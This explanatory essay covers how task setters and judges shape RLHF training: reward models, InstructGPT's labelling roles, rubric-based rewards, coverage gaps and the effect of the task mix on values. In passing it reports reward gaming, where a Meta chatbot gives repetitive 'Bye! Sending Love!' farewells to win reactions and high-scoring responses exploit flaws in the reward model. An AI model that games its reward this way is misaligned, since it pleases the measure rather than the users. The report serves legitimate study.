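# When the people who pose tasks also judge them during training

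## Who sets the tasks and who judges them in training on human feedback

Training on human feedback, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), teaches an AI system, typically a language model, from people's judgments of what it does. Developers use it for work that no program can grade, such as a polite email, a market analysis or a long conversation. Somebody has to supply tasks for the system to attempt, and somebody has to judge which attempts were good.

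In training on human feedback, people choose the tasks a system practises and decide what counts as doing them well. Often the same people do both. For example, a contractor types a question and then picks the better of two answers, or a chatbot user asks for a recipe and taps a heart under the reply. Other projects divide the work differently, which affects what distortions can arise.

### The training loop

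The setter is the person who chooses or writes a task, the agent is the system in training, and the judge is the person who scores the agent's behaviour or picks the better of two responses. For example, a setter might ask for a short note declining a wedding invitation. The agent writes two notes, and the judge reads both and prefers the first. A self-judged task is one where the setter and the judge are the same person.

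Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so developers use them to fit a reward model, which predicts how good a judge would find a response. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each response *y* to a task *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*) and turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the judge prefers the first:

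$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores the first note 2.0 and the second 0.9. The difference is 1.1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.75 that the judge picks the first note. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual verdict. The judge picked the first note, so the penalty is small, about 0.29. Had the judge picked the second, the penalty would have been about 1.39, and training would have lowered the first score relative to the second. The formula is still in use. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes training Meta's social chatbots with it.

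Each prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both would not change it. The comparisons therefore teach the reward model which of two answers to the same task is better, but not directly whether a good answer to one task should score higher than a good answer to another.

The last step adjusts the policy, the agent's learned way of choosing responses. The developer draws tasks from a collection, has the policy respond, scores the responses with the reward model and changes the policy to raise its average reward. A penalty for differing from the starting model discourages text that the reward model overrates.

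That average is taken over the task mix, the distribution of tasks on which developers train or score the agent, so common tasks affect it more than rare ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports that 45.6 percent of customers' prompts asked for open-ended generation and 1.9 percent asked the model to extract information from a text. With that mix, a gain in generation counts 24 times as much as an equal gain in extraction.

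In training on human feedback, judges compare responses on one set of tasks, and the policy practises on another. Where the second set differs from the first, the reward model has to score responses to kinds of task that no judge saw. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a Meta chatbot against three reward models at once and found it important to give each reward model tasks from its own domain.

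Developers usually repeat the loop. Meta went through six rounds for the model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), collecting new preferences each time and making the prompts more complex in response to the model's improvement.

### Four ways to divide the work

In the simplest arrangement, the same person sets the task and judges the responses. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses from different variants of the model, using criteria from Meta. Anthropic collected its early helpfulness and harmlessness data in much the same way. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena also vote on answers to their own questions.

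In a looser arrangement, the same pool of workers sets and judges tasks, but workers do not have to judge the tasks they set. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI called labellers, wrote some of the prompts and ranked the responses. The published counts distinguish labellers from customers but do not identify individual labellers, so they cannot be used to determine how often labellers ranked responses to their own prompts.

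In other projects, different people set the tasks and judge the responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) took prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and ShareGPT. More than 6,400 hired annotators from 77 countries and regions then judged new responses, with three to five of them independently judging each sample. The final dataset holds 40,476 samples. In longer conversations, the team at NVIDIA also replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with replies from other models, so a judge could be reading a follow-up question that the user had written in reaction to a different answer.

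The fourth arrangement splits the judge's job. The setter writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response has to meet, and other people or a model check responses against it. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a test of instruction following with 1,645 prompts. The annotator who wrote each prompt also wrote up to 20 criteria for it, and OpenAI's o3-mini model checked whether a response met each one. *Autorubric* (2026) applied this method to training, using 402 of those prompts and their expert-written criteria to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. Responses improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and fact remained unresolved.

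A setter who writes the rubric comes closer to judging their own task than the use of an outside scorer suggests. The scorer may decide whether a reply recommends five to eight hikes, but not whether the number of hikes should matter. The setter makes that decision by design because, as He and colleagues explain, having one annotator write both the prompt and the rubric reduces mismatches between what the prompt is meant to ask for and what the rubric rewards.

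### InstructGPT's division of roles

InstructGPT is now history, but OpenAI published unusually exact figures for it, and they show one project passing through several arrangements. Labellers first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked sets of four to nine responses to train the reward model. In the final stage the policy practised against that reward model. The sources of the training prompts changed at each stage:

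| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total | Source of the answer or verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | Labellers wrote an answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | Labellers ranked responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | The reward model scored responses |

Labellers supplied 89 percent of the demonstration prompts, a fifth of the reward-model prompts and none of the reinforcement-learning prompts. The first figure overstates how many separate ideas they had, because labellers sometimes wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers built several training items from it.

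Labellers wrote prompts to get the project started, because customers of the earlier GPT-3 models seldom sent plain instructions. OpenAI asked them for arbitrary tasks, for instructions with examples, and for prompts that matched uses people had described when applying for access. For this last group, labellers chose only the wording, since the applicants had already chosen the kind of task.

In the final stage, customers set the tasks and a reward model, rather than a person, scored each response. The reward model was trained on labellers' preferences, so people who did not know the customers still judged the responses indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller who reads only the prompt may mistake what the customer wanted. They told labellers to infer the customer's intent as best they could and to skip prompts whose task was very unclear. Skipping these prompts also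 removes them from the tasks the reward model learns from.

OpenAI chose its judges partly for their agreement with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses that the researchers had also labelled. The researchers preferred candidates whose labels matched their own, with a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement on each task. They also considered how well candidates answered sensitive prompts and which topics or groups the candidates felt able to assess.

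OpenAI checked in two ways whether its labellers had unusual preferences. It hired a second group from the same vendors, without the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. The researchers also split their training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the verdicts of four and used them to predict the verdicts of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6 percent, slightly below the 72.4 percent for labellers whose verdicts had been used in training. I read these results as good evidence against strong individual quirks, but weak evidence about anything the whole pool had in common.

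The customers were also a particular group. OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which skewed the group towards people in the company's networks.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Developers have since disclosed less. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what they publish, found that Meta's reports after Llama 2 contained no further information on how it hires annotators, and that the Llama 4 documentation contained only a vague remark about classifiers that help select good prompts. Papers, company notices and press reports can show that a practice exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how common it is.

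Product users now sometimes judge the answers to their own requests, as when ChatGPT shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, regard users as the best experts on answers to their own questions, but point out that nobody checks whether users are paying attention. They propose showing answers from two different models and estimating each user's attentiveness from that user's choices. If 70 percent of people would prefer model A's answer, a fully attentive user picks A with probability 0.7, a half-attentive user with probability 0.6, and a user who clicks at random with probability 0.5.

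The method can mistake careful users for ones who click at random, because users judge the answers to their own questions. Users who ask questions on which the two models do equally well will split their votes evenly however carefully they read. Cai and Li's main analysis avoids this problem by assuming that model A has the same average advantage on every user's questions. They suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account where that assumption fails.

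Meta has tried a lighter signal, in which users judge replies to their own requests by attaching a heart emoji, a "Love" reaction. Only about 0.1 percent of the chatbot's messages receive one. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict when a user would give this reaction. In a live test, giving the signal more weight in training raised the rate of Love reactions by 28 percent, but too much weight also produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which were an easy way to please users.

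Nie and colleagues, the team behind Meta's chat characters, were more cautious about using users' reactions. They made annotators' preferences the main reward because users' reactions remained noisy after filtering, and they left the effective use of those reactions in reinforcement learning as an open problem. Their paid annotators work in two ways. In one, they read finished conversations, including real users' conversations, and judge the last response. In the other, they chat with the character themselves and judge each reply as it comes. The project therefore combines judgments from people who set the tasks with judgments from people who did not.

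Anthropic collects feedback from both users and hired workers. Its *model training notice* lists conversations that users submit as feedback among its training data, though that alone does not mean that a user's rating serves as a reward. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes a passage from the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 stating that workers on outside platforms select preferred responses and carry out adversarial testing. Selecting responses is judging, and adversarial testing involves setting tasks, but the passage does not specify whether the same workers do both.

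The other main practice is to pay experts to write both the tasks and the standards for judging answers. According to a press feature excerpted by beSpacific, AI companies pay professionals billions of dollars in total to write such criteria. The Chinese version, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows Katya, a former journalist who found work through the data company Mercor. On her first project, she and hundreds of others wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Other workers reviewed the results. After that project ended abruptly, she took a job Mercor offered her rating real users' conversations, many apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English.

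*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows expert work in more detail, although it is a test and not a training set. Thirty-eight professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting produced 80 tasks. For each task, the same professional wrote the prompt, drew up roughly 15 to 60 criteria and scored three models' responses, which took 10 to 20 hours. When two other experts rescored 1,127 pairs of responses and criteria, agreement reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This strong agreement concerns only whether responses met existing criteria. The choice of criteria seems less settled, since reviewers marked 41.4 percent of them as needing improvement at some stage.

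Writing rubrics by hand is too slow for large training runs, so models have begun to write them. For their training experiments, He and colleagues used human-written prompts but had a model write the rubrics after training it on thousands of expert examples. A second model applied them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) generated criteria from reference answers, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) generated them from the prompts alone. In this last case, there are no human verdicts to compare with the task setters' own, and people influence training mainly by choosing the tasks. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) still uses expert guidance to build rewards for agents.

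### Hard cases

When one worker writes a prompt and a colleague ranks the answers under the same instructions, the colleague is a third-party judge, because they did not set the task and may not know what the setter had in mind. But both come from the same pool of workers, and they may share an employer, a training course and habits.

Such habits may have affected the HelpSteer3 data. Annotators from one vendor, Scale AI, mostly gave firm verdicts that one response was better, while those from another, Translated, more often gave verdicts close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors may have trained their workers differently, though they also note that Translated's workers may have had easier prompts. If training is the cause, having a different worker from the same vendor judge the responses would not reveal its effect. A useful description of a dataset therefore has to record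 whether the same person set the tasks and judged the responses, and whether the same pool of workers did.

It is harder to say whether a company that writes the instructions for both roles counts as a setter or a judge. In its *Example RLHF guidelines*, Mercor tells workers to write open-ended prompts on assigned topics and to avoid yes-or-no questions. The same workers then rank the answers by helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. The worker is still both setter and judge, since Mercor doesn't write the individual prompts or rank the answers. But the guidelines influence both the mix of tasks and the rankings, and would still do so if Mercor hired different people for the two jobs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this kind of influence in their own project, listing the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions among the people whose preferences InstructGPT reflects.

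If a company dictates the exact question and the worker only types it in, the company, not the worker, has set the task. In most real cases, the company chooses the kind of task and the worker chooses the specific task.

### The gaps to examine

Four problems can arise from these arrangements, and separating the setter from the judge does not deal with all of them:

- A coverage gap exists when kinds of task that matter in use are rare or absent in the task mix. A different judge cannot supply a verdict on a task that nobody set.
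- A selection effect distorts an average score when the chance of choosing a task is related to the score or error on it. If setters keep only the prompts that a model fails, for example, its average on those prompts will understate its ability on the full range.
- Confounding arises when a trait of the rater influences both the task they set and the response they prefer. People who like detail may ask broader questions and also favour longer answers.
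- Shared error arises when setter and judge hold the same false belief or follow the same faulty instruction. A setter may build a mistaken date into a question, and a judge with the same mistake will reward the agent for accepting it.

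## How the task mix shapes what the agent can do

A coverage gap in the task mix can leave an agent unskilled at tasks that users bring but that nobody set in training. Let *p*(*x*) be the share of task *x* in the training mix, *q*(*x*) its share in actual use, and *R*(*x*) the agent's expected reward on it. Training raises the first of these averages, while users experience the second:

$$J_{\text{train}} = \sum_x p(x)\,R(x) \qquad\qquad J_{\text{use}} = \sum_x q(x)\,R(x)$$

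A task with *p*(*x*) = 0 adds nothing to the first average. The agent can still get better or worse at it, but only through generalisation, when practice on other tasks changes how it handles this one.

Suppose an assistant practises only recipes and letters, while a fifth of its users' requests concern tax forms. Training raises its score on recipes and letters from 0.5 to 0.9. If its score on tax forms stays at 0.5, its average in use is 0.82. If training lowers that score to 0.3, the average is 0.78. The training average is 0.9 in both cases, so the developer cannot tell them apart without setting tasks about tax forms.

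### Setting tasks in a simulated house

Between 2020 and 2022, DeepMind ran experiments in which people set tasks for an agent in a simulated 3D house. The researchers first recorded people working in pairs. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Interactive Agents Group, 2020), a setter typed an instruction or a question, and a solver steered a robot body around rooms full of toys and furniture to carry it out or answer it.

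In a small fraction of episodes, the setters could ask for anything. In the rest, the researchers showed them one of 24 prompts, such as one telling them to have the other player lift something, and sometimes added a modifier, such as referring to objects by colour. They did this to control how often certain words, skills and kinds of interaction appeared.

The researchers sorted interactions into questions, instructions, play and dialogue, but collected only questions and instructions. Within those two types the setters were inventive, producing 320,144 different utterances in 610,608 episodes, but more utterances of the same types would not have taught the agent to play.

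An agent then learned to imitate these recordings. The group used imitation before feedback because feedback on a beginner is nearly useless. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, evaluators give almost every attempt the same verdict.

Human feedback came in the second step. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022), people set tasks for the imitation-trained agent in five-minute episodes, either freely or from prompts. Raters later watched recordings from the agent's viewpoint and marked when it moved towards or away from the setter's goal. They made 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, about 14 per episode.

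The team did not ask raters to compare two episodes, because episodes with different rooms and different tasks are hard to compare. It compared moments within one episode instead. The reward model gave a utility *U* to everything that had happened up to a given moment, and a positive mark between two moments counted as a preference for the later one. Apart from that, the formula was the Bradley-Terry model. The agent's reward at each step was the change in utility:

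$$r_t = U(x_{t+1}) - U(x_t)$$

These changes add up to the utility at the end of the episode minus the utility at the start.

In the final evaluation, setters worked with the agent live and judged their own tasks. They gave an average of 3.5 instructions per episode and reported whether each interaction had succeeded. The agent succeeded 89 percent of the time. The paper reports this as 93 percent of the human level in some places and 92 percent in others, which implies that people in the solver's role succeeded about 96 or 97 percent of the time.

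The team also trained agents on six scripted tasks: going somewhere, lifting an object, placing one object next to another, naming a colour, counting, and answering whether something exists. A program wrote the instructions and checked the results. These agents did well on the six tasks. Human raters then judged ten attempts at each of 162 scenarios, taken from sessions in which the team had asked people to challenge the agent. The agents trained on scripted tasks scored poorly, while those trained on people's tasks and judgments beat agents trained only by imitation.

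The setters' instructions suggest why, because some describe objects instead of naming them. One asked for "2 water swimming objects", and another asked the agent to place an object used for drying next to an object for sitting on. An agent that has only practised putting one named object next to another has learned the movement, but not how to work out which object the setter means.

The comparison changes both the tasks and the source of the reward, so it does not isolate the effect of the task mix. Training an agent with human marks on the six scripted tasks would have separated the two. Still, the agent clearly learned the six skills from the scripted rewards, so the narrow set of tasks is the likelier reason it failed elsewhere. The team also favours this explanation, but qualifies it with "presumably".

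In a further experiment, the team had setters ask the imitation-trained agent only to build towers, with varied materials and locations, and collected 55,000 episodes. The team gathered marks on these episodes, fitted a reward model and trained a new agent, then repeated the process with 66,000 more episodes. The second new agent outscored people on a set of tower-building scenarios. Agents can evidently improve quickly at a task when setters concentrate on it. The test covered only towers, so it doesn't show whether the agent's other skills improved or suffered.

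### Tasks that the training method left out

The way DeepMind used its recordings created another coverage gap. Training against live people would have been too slow, so software restored the original room and replayed the setter's behaviour while the agent acted freely. A recorded setter cannot respond to anything new, so if the agent asks whether to fetch the white ball or the red one, it gets no answer. Raters were told to count a relevant question like this as progress, but the agent could never practise using the answer. It could also practise only tasks that people had already set.

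The team tried to get around this with artificial setters, which it trained to imitate people giving instructions. In live evaluation, agents trained with artificial setters did as well as agents trained with recordings. They did significantly worse on the challenging scenarios, but both groups did equally well on an easier set. The artificial setters probably posed too few difficult tasks during training, and the people in the live evaluation probably posed too few to reveal this weakness.

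The marks had a similar limit, because raters find it easier to see immediate progress than to judge a long plan. Under the guidelines, raters were to mark it as a mistake when the agent knocked over other objects or wandered into the wrong room. But if a setter asks the agent to put a large box on a full shelf, the agent has to take things off first, and a reward model trained on such marks may penalise this. The team warns that agents trained this way may be short-sighted, avoiding a step that raters often marked as a mistake even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

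Raters can also mark only what they have seen an agent do. As training changes the agent's behaviour, the reward model becomes less reliable and the developer needs new marks. A task mix with the right instructions can therefore still lack the situations that a more skilled agent would get into while following them.

### What people ask for when they can choose

A developer who lets people ask for whatever they like still gets a particular mix of tasks. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. By February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes. The site offers suggestions to visitors who are unsure what to type, but fewer than 6 percent of queries use them.

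The site doesn't restrict prompts, but the mix of topics still depends on who uses it. Science and technology make up 17.7 percent of topics and education makes up 14.3 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for law and 3.2 percent for health. The team suspects that heavy use in schools and universities explains some of this difference. Pix, a French platform for digital skills, has built the site into its AI course, and the team expects more than 1.5 million students to use it that way in 2026.

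Termignon and colleagues expect work tasks to be underrepresented, because the site may publish any prompt and users are reluctant to submit confidential material. They also think visitors who come to compare models may write short, simplified prompts, whereas someone with a real task would have to explain it. These are the team's judgements, not measurements. The site does not record users' age, profession or education, so the team cannot correct the mix by giving more weight to underrepresented groups.

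People also seem to fit their requests to what they think a system can do. *Search Arena* (2025) compares a voting site for models that can search the web with the general text version of Chatbot Arena. Requests for current facts made up 61 percent of prompts on the search site and 25 percent on the text site. Programming made up 8 percent on the search site and 23 percent on the text site, and creative writing 5 percent and 20 percent. The two sites may attract different visitors, so web search may not account for the whole difference. If people do choose requests this way, though, a weakness can persist because users who believe an agent is bad at something stop asking for it, and the agent gets no practice.

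The mix also changes as people gain experience. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) studies WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations that supplied some of HelpSteer3's prompts, and includes a close reading of 90 pairs of prompts. Early prompts tended to be casual, such as a request for sentences with the word "impartial". Later ones were longer and more often specified structure and format. Heavy users often reused a template, which suggests that the chatbot had become part of their work. Sites that people visit to try out models would miss many of these tasks.

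Differences in the task mix affect what a model can do, at least on tests that resemble its training tasks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that training on Chatbot Arena data significantly raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test whose results closely track Chatbot Arena's.

Seegmiller and Preum tested the effect directly. They grouped WildChat users by how early they arrived and how much they wrote, then fine-tuned three small models on each group's prompts to imitate the original chatbot's responses. They compared each model with one trained on prompts from the group that supplied the test prompts. Models trained on a different group lost 88 percent of these comparisons and won 2 percent. Models whose training prompts merely came from earlier months lost 44 percent and won 37 percent.

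The direction of this result is plausible, but there is reason to doubt its size. Prompts from different user groups were more similar than prompts from different months (about 0.61 versus 0.54 on the study's main scale, where 1 means identical), yet the losses between groups were much larger. This is partly because both models in the comparison over time had learned from the earlier months. Because templates were repeated, the home group's model may also have trained on near-copies of the test prompts. The judge was another model, GPT-4o, and the training involved no human feedback.

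### Harder tasks and different tasks

A capable model may not need practice on every task, which would ease worries about coverage. If it learns general skills, easy tasks could prepare it for hard ones, and mathematics could prepare it for planning. This would help with human feedback, because people can set and judge easy tasks more reliably. Most of the evidence comes from training in which a program checks the answers or the model imitates worked examples. These methods remove most of the uncertainty about human judges, so the effect of the tasks is easier to see.

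Studies disagree about how well training at one level of difficulty carries over to others. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) rated the difficulty of questions from thousands of language models' results on them. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model but compares a test-taker's ability with a question's difficulty. They split each of six datasets into ten levels, fine-tuned models of up to 14 billion parameters on one level and tested them on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap grew, whether the test questions were easier or harder than the training questions. Across large gaps, the trained model sometimes did worse than before training.

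Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, mostly had little correlation with how hard tasks were for models. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics dataset. Setters who try to cover a wide range of difficulty may therefore cover a narrow range for the model.

Reinforcement learning seems to do better than the imitation training that Kordi and colleagues used. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) used several methods to train models on easy instances of a problem, such as three-step plans, then tested them on harder ones, such as five-step plans. Every method helped except plain fine-tuning on examples. In mathematics, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved results on unseen problems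 from school level to competition level.

In these studies, training transferred poorly to different tasks. The study of procedures found almost no transfer, and sometimes harm, when a similar procedure appeared in a different representation. Practice with code, for example, did not carry over. A two-stage training schedule helped considerably, but the developer had to know about the problem and plan the training data accordingly. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* likewise found little gain outside mathematics, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

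Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show how unpredictable the side effects can be. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and trained another copy of Qwen with 5,000 programming problems added. Some of the scores, in percent, were:

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, maths | Qwen, maths and code | Gemma before | Gemma, maths |
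|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Both models improved at mathematics. On planning, programming and tool use, one improved and the other got worse, though both trained on the same problems. Adding code clearly improved programming, but Qwen declined slightly further at using tools and following instructions.

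Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which an agent first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Training favours the strategies that work on the practice tasks, and similar new tasks inherit those preferences. Call the favoured strategies *S* and the strategies that would work on the new task *M*. After training, the chance of picking a strategy that works is the starting model's probability of picking one in both sets, divided by its probability of picking one in *S*:

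$$P_{\text{after}}(M) = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(S \cap M)}{P_{\text{before}}(S)}$$

Suppose the starting model calculates directly half the time, tries every case 30 percent of the time and works backwards 20 percent of the time, and only working backwards solves the new task. If practice leaves only direct calculation and working backwards, the chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. If practice leaves only direct calculation and trying every case, the chance falls to zero, and the model loses the ability to do the task even though nobody trained it to do the task badly.

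The formula depends on strong simplifying assumptions, but Qwen's solutions partly fit it. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct approaches in up to 16 attempts fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training on mathematics. But about 13 percent of the trained model's responses used an approach that none of the starting model's 16 attempts at that question had used.

Other experiments also had mixed results. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics raised a model's average puzzle score from 9.07 to 24.08 with one dataset and to 21.13 with another, but made it worse at programming. *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to write mathematical proofs with a textbook to consult. The best version gained 1.7 percentage points on a search test and 2.3 on a test of learning from context, but every version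 trained by reinforcement learning became worse at carrying out procedures. The training method also matters. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that, after training on mathematics alone, reinforcement learning preserved a more even set of skills than imitation did.

The model's existing knowledge seems to explain some of the variation. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports that training on other subjects improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, while logic, simulation and work with tables improved mainly when the training included those tasks. The paper suggests that models had seen less of these tasks in their original training text. If so, coverage gaps do the most harm on unusual tasks, which are also the ones setters are most likely to leave out. Training on all the subjects together generally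 matched or beat training on one, so broad coverage did not have to weaken performance on individual subjects.

### Choosing prompts and choosing a reward model

In training on human feedback, adding a missing task helps only if the reward model can score the responses to it.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the main ingredients of preference training on an open model with 13 billion parameters. They ranked the quality of the preference data first, followed by the learning algorithm, the reward model and, last, the prompts used to train the policy. Adding mathematics and programming prompts to an already varied set changed the average over 11 tests from 62.8 to 62.4. When they repeated this with a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 65.8 to 58.9.

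Prompts mattered much more when the team wanted one particular skill. Training the policy with a large reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8k, a test of school mathematics, raised its accuracy on that test from 46 to 62 percent. With a smaller reward model, which had been trained on a general dataset called UltraFeedback, the policy did worse when it practised on mathematics prompts than on prompts from UltraFeedback itself.

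The ranking also understates how much the choice of tasks matters. The last-ranked factor was only the additional prompts for the policy. Preference data ranked first, and every preference dataset consists of judgments on particular tasks, so switching datasets changes the tasks, the responses and the judges all at once.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on its test produced about equally good policies. Results dropped significantly when the reward model had learned from one collection of prompts and the policy practised on another, or when the two came from different base models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also found that a more accurate reward model does not necessarily train a better policy. Once a reward model is reasonably good, then, how well it matches the practice tasks can matter more than its general accuracy.

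Collecting more prompts may achieve little. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a larger set of prompts brought no improvement. About 90 percent of the new prompts already received reward scores above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and high-scoring responses often exploited flaws in the reward model. The paper proposes starting training with the prompts that scored lowest, after adjusting for differences between subjects.

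*Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, directly compares prompts that users wrote for their own purposes with prompts that raters wrote. The user prompts came from HelpSteer3, and the rater prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early helpfulness and harmlessness data. The HelpSteer3 prompts were more varied, but the reward model could not score responses to them reliably. Reward rose slowly with these prompts, and the trained model became worse at scientific reasoning and at following instructions. The developers therefore used the HH-RLHF prompts for the final version.

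## How the task mix shapes the agent's values

For practical purposes, an agent's values are the considerations that determine its choices when different considerations conflict. A user who asks for comments on a weak poem forces an assistant to choose between candour and tact. If the assistant regularly points out the weak lines, it values candour over tact, regardless of what it would write in an essay on honesty. Most requests contain no such conflict. A recipe for lentil soup can be clear or muddled, but writing it doesn't require a choice between candour and tact.

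A short argument connects values of this kind to the people who set tasks:

1. A judge's verdict teaches a value only when the two responses differ in it.
2. Setters decide how often tasks that produce such differences occur.
3. Setters therefore influence the agent's values before any judge gives a verdict.

Judges still decide whether candour or tact wins. The argument is about which conflicts come before them, and how often.

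### Responses that differ in a value

The Bradley-Terry model shows why a verdict can be silent about a value. Suppose the reward for a response has two parts:

$$r(x,y) = w\,v(y) + u(x,y)$$

Here *v*(*y*) is how candid the response is, *w* is the weight that judges give to candour, and *u* covers everything else. The verdict depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so if both responses are equally candid, *w* cancels out and has no effect on how likely the verdict is.

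The same model gives a rough measure of how much *N* comparisons reveal about *w*. If *P* is the probability that the judge prefers the first response, and *u* is known, the statistical information is

$$I(w) = N \sum_x p(x)\,\mathbb{E}\left[P(1-P)\,(v_1 - v_2)^2\right]$$

and the typical error in estimating *w* is about one divided by its square root. Take 10,000 comparisons, of which 1 percent involve responses that differ in candour by one unit, with judges nearly evenly split. The information is 25 and the error is 0.2. A true weight of 0.2 would mean that judges pick the candid response 55 percent of the time, so these data could barely tell that preference from indifference. If 10 percent of the comparisons involved candour, the error would fall to about 0.06.

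Setters control only *p*(*x*) in this formula. How the responses differ depends on whoever generates them, which weakens the second step of the argument. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2026) separates a dataset's measurable preferences, the ways its paired responses differ, from its expressed preferences, the differences that predict verdicts. It compares two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model, which was asked for four responses with diverse values, and they differed in substance, such as whether they mentioned social justice or the environment. So a setter can raise a question of value, but the judge can't express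 a preference about it if the two responses don't differ on it.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tests experimentally whether such differences matter in training. It defines values more narrowly, as the stances a model takes on contested topics. The team asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, collected five answers to each, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. "Drift" is the change in the average probability over a stage of training.

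In two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the preferred and rejected responses differed mostly in length, tone and style, and barely in stance. The team then had a model write 9,453 pairs of responses, each with one for a position and one against it. They trained models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model. When the supportive response was the preferred one, a small Llama model's support on immigration rose by 0.53, compared with a reported rise of 0.02 after DPO on UltraFeedback.

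However, contrast alone did not always change the model's stance. Reinforcement learning against a reward model, the method described earlier for InstructGPT, left support on immigration unchanged even with the new pairs. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for differing from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. Training on UltraFeedback also caused some drift, despite the lack of contrast in its pairs. The team calls this drift minimal, but support on climate change rose by 0.20 with reinforcement learning and by 0.27 with a third method, SimPO. Small differences in stance may have added up, or a more agreeable style may have been mistaken for support. The first step of the argument therefore tends to hold, but how strongly depends on the training method.

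### How rarely a conflict comes up

Explicit requests for a moral view can be very rare. Of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model, 1.1 percent contained a request for a moral judgement. That would be about 365 prompts, though OpenAI changed its tags during the project and labellers did not apply every tag to every prompt. Another 0.4 percent contained an explicit safety constraint.

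These figures understate how often values conflict. Helpfulness and caution can conflict in a question about medication even when it doesn't ask for a moral opinion, and 6.9 percent of the same prompts involved sensitive content. Still, the agent can learn little about such conflicts from most of the tasks.

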